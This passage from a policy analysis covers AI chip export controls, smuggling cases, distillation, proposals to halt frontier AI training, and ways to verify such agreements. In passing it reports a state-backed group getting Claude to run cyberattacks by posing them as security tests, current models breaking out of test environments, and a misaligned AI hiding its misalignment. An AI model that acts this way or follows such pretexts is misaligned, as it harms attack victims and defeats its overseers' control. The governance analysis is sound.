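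In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed that position with a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

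The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 of these chips would take about 50 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. They would take about five months to match the training run of DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. So the rule leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute to run models and train small ones, but far too little to train a frontier model.

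The rule may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. But the rule's legal basis is open to challenge, since BIS had earlier asked Congress for a new law granting it this authority.

### Smuggling

Prosecutors have described smuggling on a scale that could matter for training. In March 2026 they charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers worth $2.5 billion and at least $510 million worth went to China. Assuming such servers cost about $40,000 per chip, a figure that is not from the indictment, $510 million would buy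 about 13,000 chips. If one developer had them all and ran them at 40% of an H100's maximum speed, it could complete a training run as large as Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 in about five months. The FBI also said that the defendants set up fake equipment to pass inventory audits, so anyone who plans to verify a treaty by counting chips will have to expect the same trick.

In an earlier and much smaller case, the US Department of Justice announced charges in November 2025 against four people over an alleged smuggling conspiracy that began in September 2023. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that about 400 older A100 chips reached China through third countries and that a Florida company calling itself an estate agency served as a front. Investigators stopped two further shipments, of newer chips.

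The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, is less clear. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarises a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its monitoring flagged suspicious activity, and its agents inspected the company in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over, but the statement announces no charges. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission for those shipments.

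Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no sign of diverted chips, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, which names Alibaba as Megaspeed's largest customer. If Alibaba only rented chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, it was using the gap that BIS closed in November and nobody smuggled anything, but someone probably broke the law if the chips themselves went to China.

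The joint statement reports 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Most public information about these cases is still allegation, and nobody can tell how many shipments investigators missed from the ones they caught.

### How a lead leaks

A country can lose its lead in models without losing any chips. The simplest way this can happen is that companies publish their models. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, and Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average. Running one takes much less hardware than training one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fit in the memory of about ten Rubin chips or twenty Ascend 950DTs, with some extra for the calculation. The 400 A100s in the Florida case could hold several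 copies.

Once a model is public, its developer can't withdraw it, see who uses it or stop users from removing its safeguards. The safeguards may be weak anyway. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and it completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows more danger to small and poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones. UK AISI estimates that one long run costs only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

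In distillation, the copying that Bessent complained about, a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the replies, including the reasoning steps when those are visible. The developer's model then learns from worked solutions it would otherwise have to find by expensive trial and error. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic attributed about 16 million such exchanges to Chinese companies in February 2026 and 151 million to Alibaba alone in September. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation.

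American companies have tried to stop their models from being copied. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk points out that hiding a model's reasoning gives only limited protection, because when a model writes software on a customer's own computer, the customer can still see every file it edits and every test it runs. Copying will therefore probably remain easiest in programming, the skill that matters most for automated AI research and for hacking.

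But distillation passes on only what appears in the original model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than its general scores imply. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, so their answers would contain few good examples to learn from. If that is the reason, safeguards on American models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to Chinese ones.

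Stealing a model's parameters would give the thief all of its skills at once, including those that safeguards hide. A model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, and a thief could copy it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in under three days. How much China has gained this way is unknown. ChinaTalk lists model theft as a possible channel but doesn't estimate its contribution. Ideas also move in both directions between China and the United States through published research and conversations between researchers. American companies, for example, have adopted Chinese methods for using chips efficiently.

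IFP's estimate of how much time China gains by copying American models is directly relevant to a halt. IFP expects the United States to lead by about 13 months if it has 16 times as much compute, and estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months. The remaining lead is close to the lag that Epoch measures. Because evidence on distillation is scarce, this split is much less certain than the 13-month total. ChinaTalk suspects that copying in the wider sense saves China somewhat more time.

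If these figures are right and American companies stopped training today, Chinese developers could draw level in six or seven months by copying existing models. They would then have nothing left to copy, and could not move ahead until their own research reached today's American level, in about month 13. In a halt of up to a year, the United States would therefore lose most of its lead, but China would not be clearly ahead. This calculation does not account for copied models speeding up Chinese research, which could considerably shorten the time between drawing level and moving ahead. It also assumes that the ratio of compute stays the same.

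The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much time a partial slowdown would lose. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, that amount is a little over three months. If the American government halved its companies' training compute, they would lose about three months, roughly half of their present lead, and would still be ahead. Delaying releases might reduce the lead less, because Chinese developers would have to wait for new models to copy. ChinaTalk expects that holding models back for six months of safety testing would leave the true gap about the same, or even widen it. This weakens the claim that long testing gives China the lead, at least while copying accounts for so much of Chinese progress.

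### Russia, Iran and North Korea

None of these measurements gives a lag for Russia, Iran or North Korea, because the evaluators compared American models with Chinese ones. Epoch's finding that every leading model since 2023 was American shows only that these three states have not led. Their stocks of AI chips are also hard to estimate, because official trade figures do not show the real destination of chips that reach an embargoed country through intermediaries. Russia probably has the strongest base of the three, since Russian companies such as Yandex and Sberbank train their own language models. But none of the three has a chip industry like China's, and the November rule on rented compute applies to them as well. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies the rule covers, including all four rivals.

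The four states' use of foreign models is easier to document. Google's threat intelligence team reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from all four had used its Gemini model. Iranian groups used it most, for tasks such as researching targets and writing phishing messages. North Koreans used it partly to draft job applications, which helps the regime secretly place workers in foreign companies. Google saw little Russian use. It concluded that Gemini helped the hackers work faster but did not give them new kinds of attack. Fox Business reported that North Korean hackers also used AI to forge military identity cards.

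That conclusion is now old. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic said the AI did most of the work and a few of the attacks succeeded. The group had got the model to carry out the attacks by presenting them as legitimate security tests.

Both reports rely on what a company could see on its own service. A hacker who downloads an open model and runs it on private hardware leaves no such record, so American products are probably overrepresented in the known cases. An opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon claims that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight hacking program against Taiwanese government websites. The piece gives few details, but the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that such an attack is technically possible.

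### Whose cooperation each rule needs

A halt on frontier training needs China's cooperation above all. Even if Russia, Iran and North Korea refused to sign, they could not train a frontier model unless someone supplied them with the chips. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers such an agreement between the NATO countries and China, with weaker states outside it. He examines the danger that an outsider gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends that members be able to leave the agreement at four months' notice, in time to respond. China would also have to enforce the ban on supplying outsiders, particularly as its own chips improve.

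The outsiders would also become more important if the limit were low or stayed in place for many years. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so Russia may later be able to train a model as capable as one that only an American or Chinese company can afford to train today.

Limits on misuse must cover all four states and criminals, because using a model takes far fewer resources than training one. An American company can close a North Korean hacker's account, but it can't stop the same person from downloading a Chinese model. If Beijing persuaded its companies to withhold the parameters of their most dangerous future models, that would restrict North Korea and criminal gangs more than any agreement North Korea might sign. Models already published would remain available. According to UK AISI's figures, defenders have had 4 to 7 months between the release of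 a closed model with new hacking capabilities and the release of an open model that matches it.

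## What a halt or a slowdown would require

The two most detailed plans for restraint begin with an agreement between the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, before researchers know how to do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year account of how the two countries could delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei's three steps and the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", are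 more modest proposals.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who must join | When it ends | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | The US and China, then nearly all states | When experts agree that going on is safe, possibly after decades | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI |
| Plan A | At first all new training, later training above a shared ceiling | The US and China, then other states with AI programmes or chip industries | Around 2040, or later if AI is still unsafe | Selling and using AI, training below the ceiling |
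| Amodei's three steps | The pace of frontier development | Single companies, then companies in democracies, then authoritarian states as far as possible | He hopes to gain a year or two | Training and technical progress, at a slower pace |
| The employees' letter | Nothing yet | The US government, working with other countries | Left for later | Everything, for now |

### The MIRI draft

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the cap in the earlier example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute to train as the upper limit allows, and Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also expect better methods to make models trained at the limit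 considerably more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days and the upper one in about five years. A university group could therefore still train small models on its own machines, but a forbidden training run on a permitted number of chips would be very slow.

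The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council and could admit other states to it. They would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure to join the agreement, and pressure those that refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They accept that the treaty would give up the American lead and that no government is ready to sign it, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

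### Plan A

In Plan A, both countries first declare their chips, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out the rules. Training resumes in the early 2030s, in data centres that each side lets the other audit. Developers may build models up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop again when AI is as good as the best human experts, and use those systems for research on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably act as people intend.

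Companies must also publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the aim as learning "what's scary" and then stopping it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the plan still advises against open weights, partly because a secret project could use a published model to automate AI research. In AI 2040's default forecast, superintelligence would arrive only two months after AI that outperforms top experts.

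Without Plan A, its authors expect superintelligence in 2030, and the plan is slow only by that comparison. In their scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, discusses it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

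The plan is weakest on how the two governments would decide what to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents settle the matter by bargaining and threats. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, objects that states sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that improvising with open research would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government that agrees to put its data centres within its rival's reach will want to know in advance who decides what is forbidden.

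Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too. IFP's estimate of what China gains by copying lends some support to this argument, but only while Chinese developers are still behind.

### Slowing first, or building the means first

Amodei's steps need no treaty at the start, since only the last of them depends on Beijing. But "pace" is much harder to define than a number of operations. Companies that agree to slow down must still decide whether that means less compute, fewer releases or less use of AI in research. The choice matters a great deal, given the earlier finding that compute did not cause the recent acceleration.

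Pachocki, who signed the employees' letter, later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The letter's request to prepare the tools first makes sense even for people who hope nobody will ever use them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the plan, getting the technology for monitoring data centres ready would take one to two years. A government that waited for an emergency before ordering it would have to halt development without monitoring or let development continue for another year or two.

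Scher and colleagues give three reasons not to put off the decision for long. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. If developers have already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains its successor. And the more chips there are, the harder they are to find.

### Why a compute cap does not stop progress

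A model's ability depends on the compute that went into it, but also on the algorithms and data its developers used. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. If that continued under a cap of C operations, a run at the cap after t years would be worth

C × 3ᵗ

operations with today's methods. At the MIRI draft's upper limit, developers could match Grok 4 in less than six years without breaking the rule. After a little over four years, a run at the lower threshold, which needs no approval, would be worth as much as one at the upper threshold today.

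Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could, with little warning, make a compute limit that had been safe too high. Someone might even find an approach different from today's that needs far less compute.

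Finke therefore treats AI development as continuing under a cap, even one below the size of current training runs. A cap alone slows development rather than halting it, which is why the MIRI draft also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods in the medium-sized runs, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

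How fast algorithms would improve under a cap is uncertain. Researchers measured the threefold rate while compute was growing rapidly, and it could fall under a cap because they need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on compute, and another thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years. Neither offers evidence for the figure. The rate could also rise above threefold if AI systems do more of the research.

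Plan A also tries to slow progress on algorithms, but by making research open rather than secret. A commenter objected that AI has advanced mostly because researchers shared their discoveries, so a serious plan would punish them for passing on new methods. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would also cause a problem if each country had inspectors in the other's laboratories, as the commenter proposed. Both governments would then know of any very efficient method, and either could use it without the other noticing.

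### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest that the limits could end once alignment researchers have solved problems for years, experts agree that their methods work, governments can control misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring is in place to continue the work. These conditions are sensible, but two rivals could disagree for a long time about whether they had met them.

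Finke looked for a model in earlier arms-control and environmental treaties, but none of them set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, and most only set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. He proposes capping training compute for five years, during which a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the cap step by step. Those conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap for two more or let it end.

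Each part of this design makes up for a weakness in another. A fixed term is easy to check, but its expiry doesn't show that AI has become safer, and developers who expect it to expire can spend the last year preparing to race. Experts can judge safety better, but governments may not accept their judgement. If a council estimated the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, a government more worried about unemployment, or more willing to take risks, might reject the result. Finke therefore lets the organisation propose the conditions and the members approve them.

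The conditions could include narrower tests, but these can mislead. In one of Finke's examples, developers paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output. After a combined 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A condition based on the number of accidents is no safer, because somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause accidents on purpose.

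Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a period Finke based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. If a member notices as soon as an outsider starts building and gives notice at once, it can train larger models from about the time the outsider's data centre opens, and it probably has better researchers. If it notices two months late, the outsider can train for two months before the member is allowed to start. A shorter notice period would protect members better against outsiders but give them less warning that another member was about to resume.

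Four months is already fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a collection of 86 international agreements. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, because states have used such clauses in disputed ways. For example, many governments do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If China were in the agreement, the case for the clause would depend on how well members could keep chips from the remaining outsiders.

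### Chips that pile up

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson applies the earlier worry about hardware accumulating during a pause to Plan A. The plan holds back software from about 2030 while the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by automated AI research, about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

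Plan A calls for destroying the new chips if the agreement fails, as thezvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, concludes that building up compute is a good idea only if the chips would really be destroyed, inspectors can reliably see what the data centres are doing, and fast growth brings large advantages. That is a lot to rely on when two rivals have stopped cooperating.

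A simpler remedy is to limit the number of chips as well. This would make the jump smaller when the halt ends, but leave people with less compute for running existing models. The MIRI draft does not clearly solve the problem, because its inspectors would track new chips but leave them in use. A shorter halt would also make the jump smaller. At the growth rate Davidson describes for 2030 to 2033, a one-year halt would make a later explosion about three times as fast, rather than 25 times.

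*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a badly managed halt can use up the political will for a better one and give away lead time. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

### Safety research without new models

Amodei's objection to the 2023 calls for a pause could apply to any halt, because problems that appear only in stronger systems are hard to study before those systems exist. Stronger systems might also do much of the research on those problems. Kokotajlo thinks that people working without AI would probably not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could plausibly do it in a few years. Plan A therefore lets AI reach the level of top human experts before its long halt.

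Scher and colleagues reply that this would be a gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and systems that can solve it may already be dangerous. The research is useful only if the systems honestly try to help, or if people can get good work out of them when they don't. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the same condition, and he concedes that a system misaligned with its developers' intentions may hide this until it no longer needs to.

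Under a halt, researchers could still learn a lot from the failures of today's models, which can already break out of a test environment and attack another company. The objection is therefore much weaker in 2026 than in 2023, at least against a halt of a few years. It is stronger against a halt of several decades, because researchers would eventually have learned most of what they could from the existing models.

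### Surveillance

At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to existing models and train specialised ones, such as voice models or AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks had previously preferred narrow technical rules but said companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

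Enforcing a halt or slowdown on the biggest training runs would hardly intrude on private life. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could require companies to declare. Inspecting those data centres would intrude on an industry, as nuclear inspections do.

Hodak's point grows stronger over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then ten years from now the 16 chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone own could do work that takes more than 900,000 chips today. Governments would then have to monitor small computers, restrict research or accept that the limit no longer worked. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence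 work. This would seriously burden those people and scientific freedom, but it would not require monitoring the whole population.

Plan A raises a different privacy problem, because it would let governments monitor much of how AI is used as well as how it is trained. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, companies could promise to keep no record of customers' conversations on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that promise. That is one in a million, in a world where almost all business and politics would pass through AI. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. If so, not every halt would require this surveillance.

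### Lost benefits

Every year of delay would postpone the benefits of stronger AI, including medical treatments. Scher and colleagues accept this. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so at some point further delay would add more risk than it removed. It puts that point decades away, not centuries.

A halt would not stop people from finding new uses for existing models. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its present level would change the world about as much as the internet did, over roughly 20 years. Hendrycks would exempt specialised medical and scientific models, and he said most leading companies have few people working on healthcare anyway, because they earn their money from coding.

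A halt delays the benefits of AI in exchange for safety. Suppose a five-year halt cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and that stronger AI, if all goes well, brings the same benefit every year for L years, counted from today. People can expect 0.95 × (L − 5) years of benefit with the halt and 0.9 × L without it, so the halt is better if L is above 95 years. Someone who thinks only of people alive today might reject it on these figures, but the calculation leaves out the lives lost in the catastrophe. Counting them makes the halt worthwhile at a much lower L. If the halt reduced the risk by only half a percentage point, L would have to be more than 900 years, again without counting those lives, so the case for a long halt depends on researchers making real progress during it.

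### Temporary limits that become permanent

A halt with a demanding exit condition could last indefinitely, because nobody can prove that superintelligence will be safe and some groups will want to keep the limits regardless of the evidence. Plan A allows its long stop to continue as long as alignment remains unsolved. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for extending temporary limits, since it had an initial term of 25 years and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

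Finke's design makes this less likely because the cap ends unless the members agree to renew it, and a single great power that wanted to resume could refuse. Agreements between rival powers have also more often ended too early than too late. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Plan A says that even a well-run halt at today's level could plausibly collapse within about a decade, which is one of its main reasons for using the time to build better AI under supervision.

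A domestic halt is more likely to become permanent than an international one, because no foreign government can end it by withdrawing. A law without an expiry date stays in force until the legislature repeals it, even if its supporters meant it to last only two years. Legislators who want a temporary halt can avoid this by writing an end date into the law.

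## Checking whether a rival has stopped

Each side in a joint halt or slowdown needs a way to check whether the other is complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into confirming that declared data centres do only what their owners declare and confirming that no large undeclared data centres exist. At a declared site, inspectors must check that the declaration is true, that it covers everything the chips did, and that the declared work is allowed.

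A government that wants to cheat will use the method inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the government will hide a data centre, and its chance of getting caught is 30%.

The checks must also work against a very rich opponent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume a state that physically controls its chips and may spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors. A measure that makes secret training 30% more expensive could deter a company but not such a state. They therefore want checks that make cheating about a hundred times as expensive or slow, though weaker checks can still help when combined.

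### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

During the Cold War, American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and a missile in a silo had only one purpose. AI models are harder to check because they are files that can be copied, so a government can never prove that it has deleted every copy. Chips are physical objects, but a data center can use the same chips to serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, and it looks the same from above on both days.

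A halt on training avoids much of the copying problem because it leaves existing models in use. Inspectors then need to watch only the training of new models, which at the frontier takes many thousands of chips that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, such as those where SMIC makes Huawei's chips.

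### Inside declared data centres

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, starting with features built into the chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved basic software. That software could make the chip sign a record of each job's code, data and resulting model. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data that only the program can read. American inspectors could use it to test a Chinese model without seeing its parameters or showing the developer their test questions.

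On-chip security features show what a chip has done more directly than any other layer of verification, but they work only if the chip's owner cannot tamper with them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certificate. In 2024 Intel reported 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Each side would also have to trust the other's suppliers, since Washington would be relying on chips from Huawei and Beijing on chips from Nvidia.

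A cheaper option is to attach a small secure processor to each existing chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record what the chip does or limit which other chips it communicates with. Because the processor can be slow and simple, it would be easier to secure than a fast AI chip, but both countries would still have to trust it.

The next layer consists of network taps, devices that record data travelling along cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies taps for every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of all the data that passes, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the developer must send the original data to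 a secure facility, which checks that the data matches the hashes and that the declared work produced it. Simple optical splitters let the developer copy and check everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls.

Random checks can be powerful even when there are far too many records to examine. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

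1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, they have a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

These taps monitor only the network connections. A developer could still train a secret model inside the building and carry it out on a hard drive, so guards and cameras must watch the doors too. Taps between individual chips could expose the training itself, but engineers would have to redesign much of the hardware there because it is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chips.

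In the third layer, sensors measure how much power the chips draw, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared work. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. An inspector can repeat the next stretch of training from one of these copies, using the declared data, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. If it does, the declared training probably happened, and the power readings help show whether the chips did anything else. But a skilled developer might design data or code that makes faked work pass, and re-running the work requires a data centre that both sides trust.

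Sensors also have a margin of error, and at a large site even a small margin can hide a lot of computing. Suppose inspectors can account for the work of 100,000 H100s to within 5%. The owner could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips all year. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 60 times the upper limit in the MIRI draft but only 6% of a cap of 10²⁷.

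Scher and Thiergart also propose a physical restriction that needs no access to code. Owners would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model to answer questions, because text needs little bandwidth (100,000 words take up less than a megabyte). But in ordinary training, groups must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, a single exchange over a link that carries one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, and a training run needs thousands of exchanges. Inspectors and cameras could confirm that nobody had changed the cables.

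The restriction would hamper work with images and video, which needs faster links, and new training methods that communicate less often could weaken it. It also suits a high limit much better than a low one. A group of 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only seven and a half months for one of 10²⁴. Under the MIRI draft's limit, the groups would therefore have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to monitor what each one did.

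### People who might reveal a violation

The other three layers rely mainly on people. A whistleblower programme would give employees a safe way to report violations, with regular in-person meetings so that their government couldn't easily silence them. Inspectors can also interview employees, who may reveal a violation without meaning to. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept messages without the other side's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

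Secrets are hard to keep in a large project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 to its Llama 3 models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of revealing a secret project, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 94%. If AI systems did most of the research and only 30 people knew, that chance would fall to 26%. It would be about as low if the government chose the 287 people so carefully that each had only a 0.1% chance of talking.

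These layers can also fail together. A government that relies on a small, loyal and closely watched team protects itself against whistleblowers, interviews and foreign recruiters at once. But such a team would struggle to build a data centre, tamper with thousands of chips and fake the records without outside help, so the technical checks make it harder to keep the team small.

### Finding undeclared chips

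Inspectors can record each new chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and shipping to a declared data centre, and later return to check random serial numbers. If 1% of registered chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of detecting at least one. Inspectors would also have to check for fake equipment, as in the Super Micro case. Cameras could watch for anyone removing chips between visits.

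Chips could also report roughly where they are. A server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip returns a reply signed with its secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres. But anyone who extracts the key could sign the reply on a different machine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state.

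Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones because nobody tracked most of them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and about 3.4 million to smaller or unknown ones. They think more research could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Governments could trace more by demanding sales records, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Epoch's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the chips.

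Satellites can help find large data centres, which need conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller sites are plausibly harder to spot. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

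Electricity records have a similar limit. By a 2023 estimate, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check individually. But millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much electricity as 100 H100s. A state could also generate its own power at a hidden site, and its electricity companies might help it cheat.

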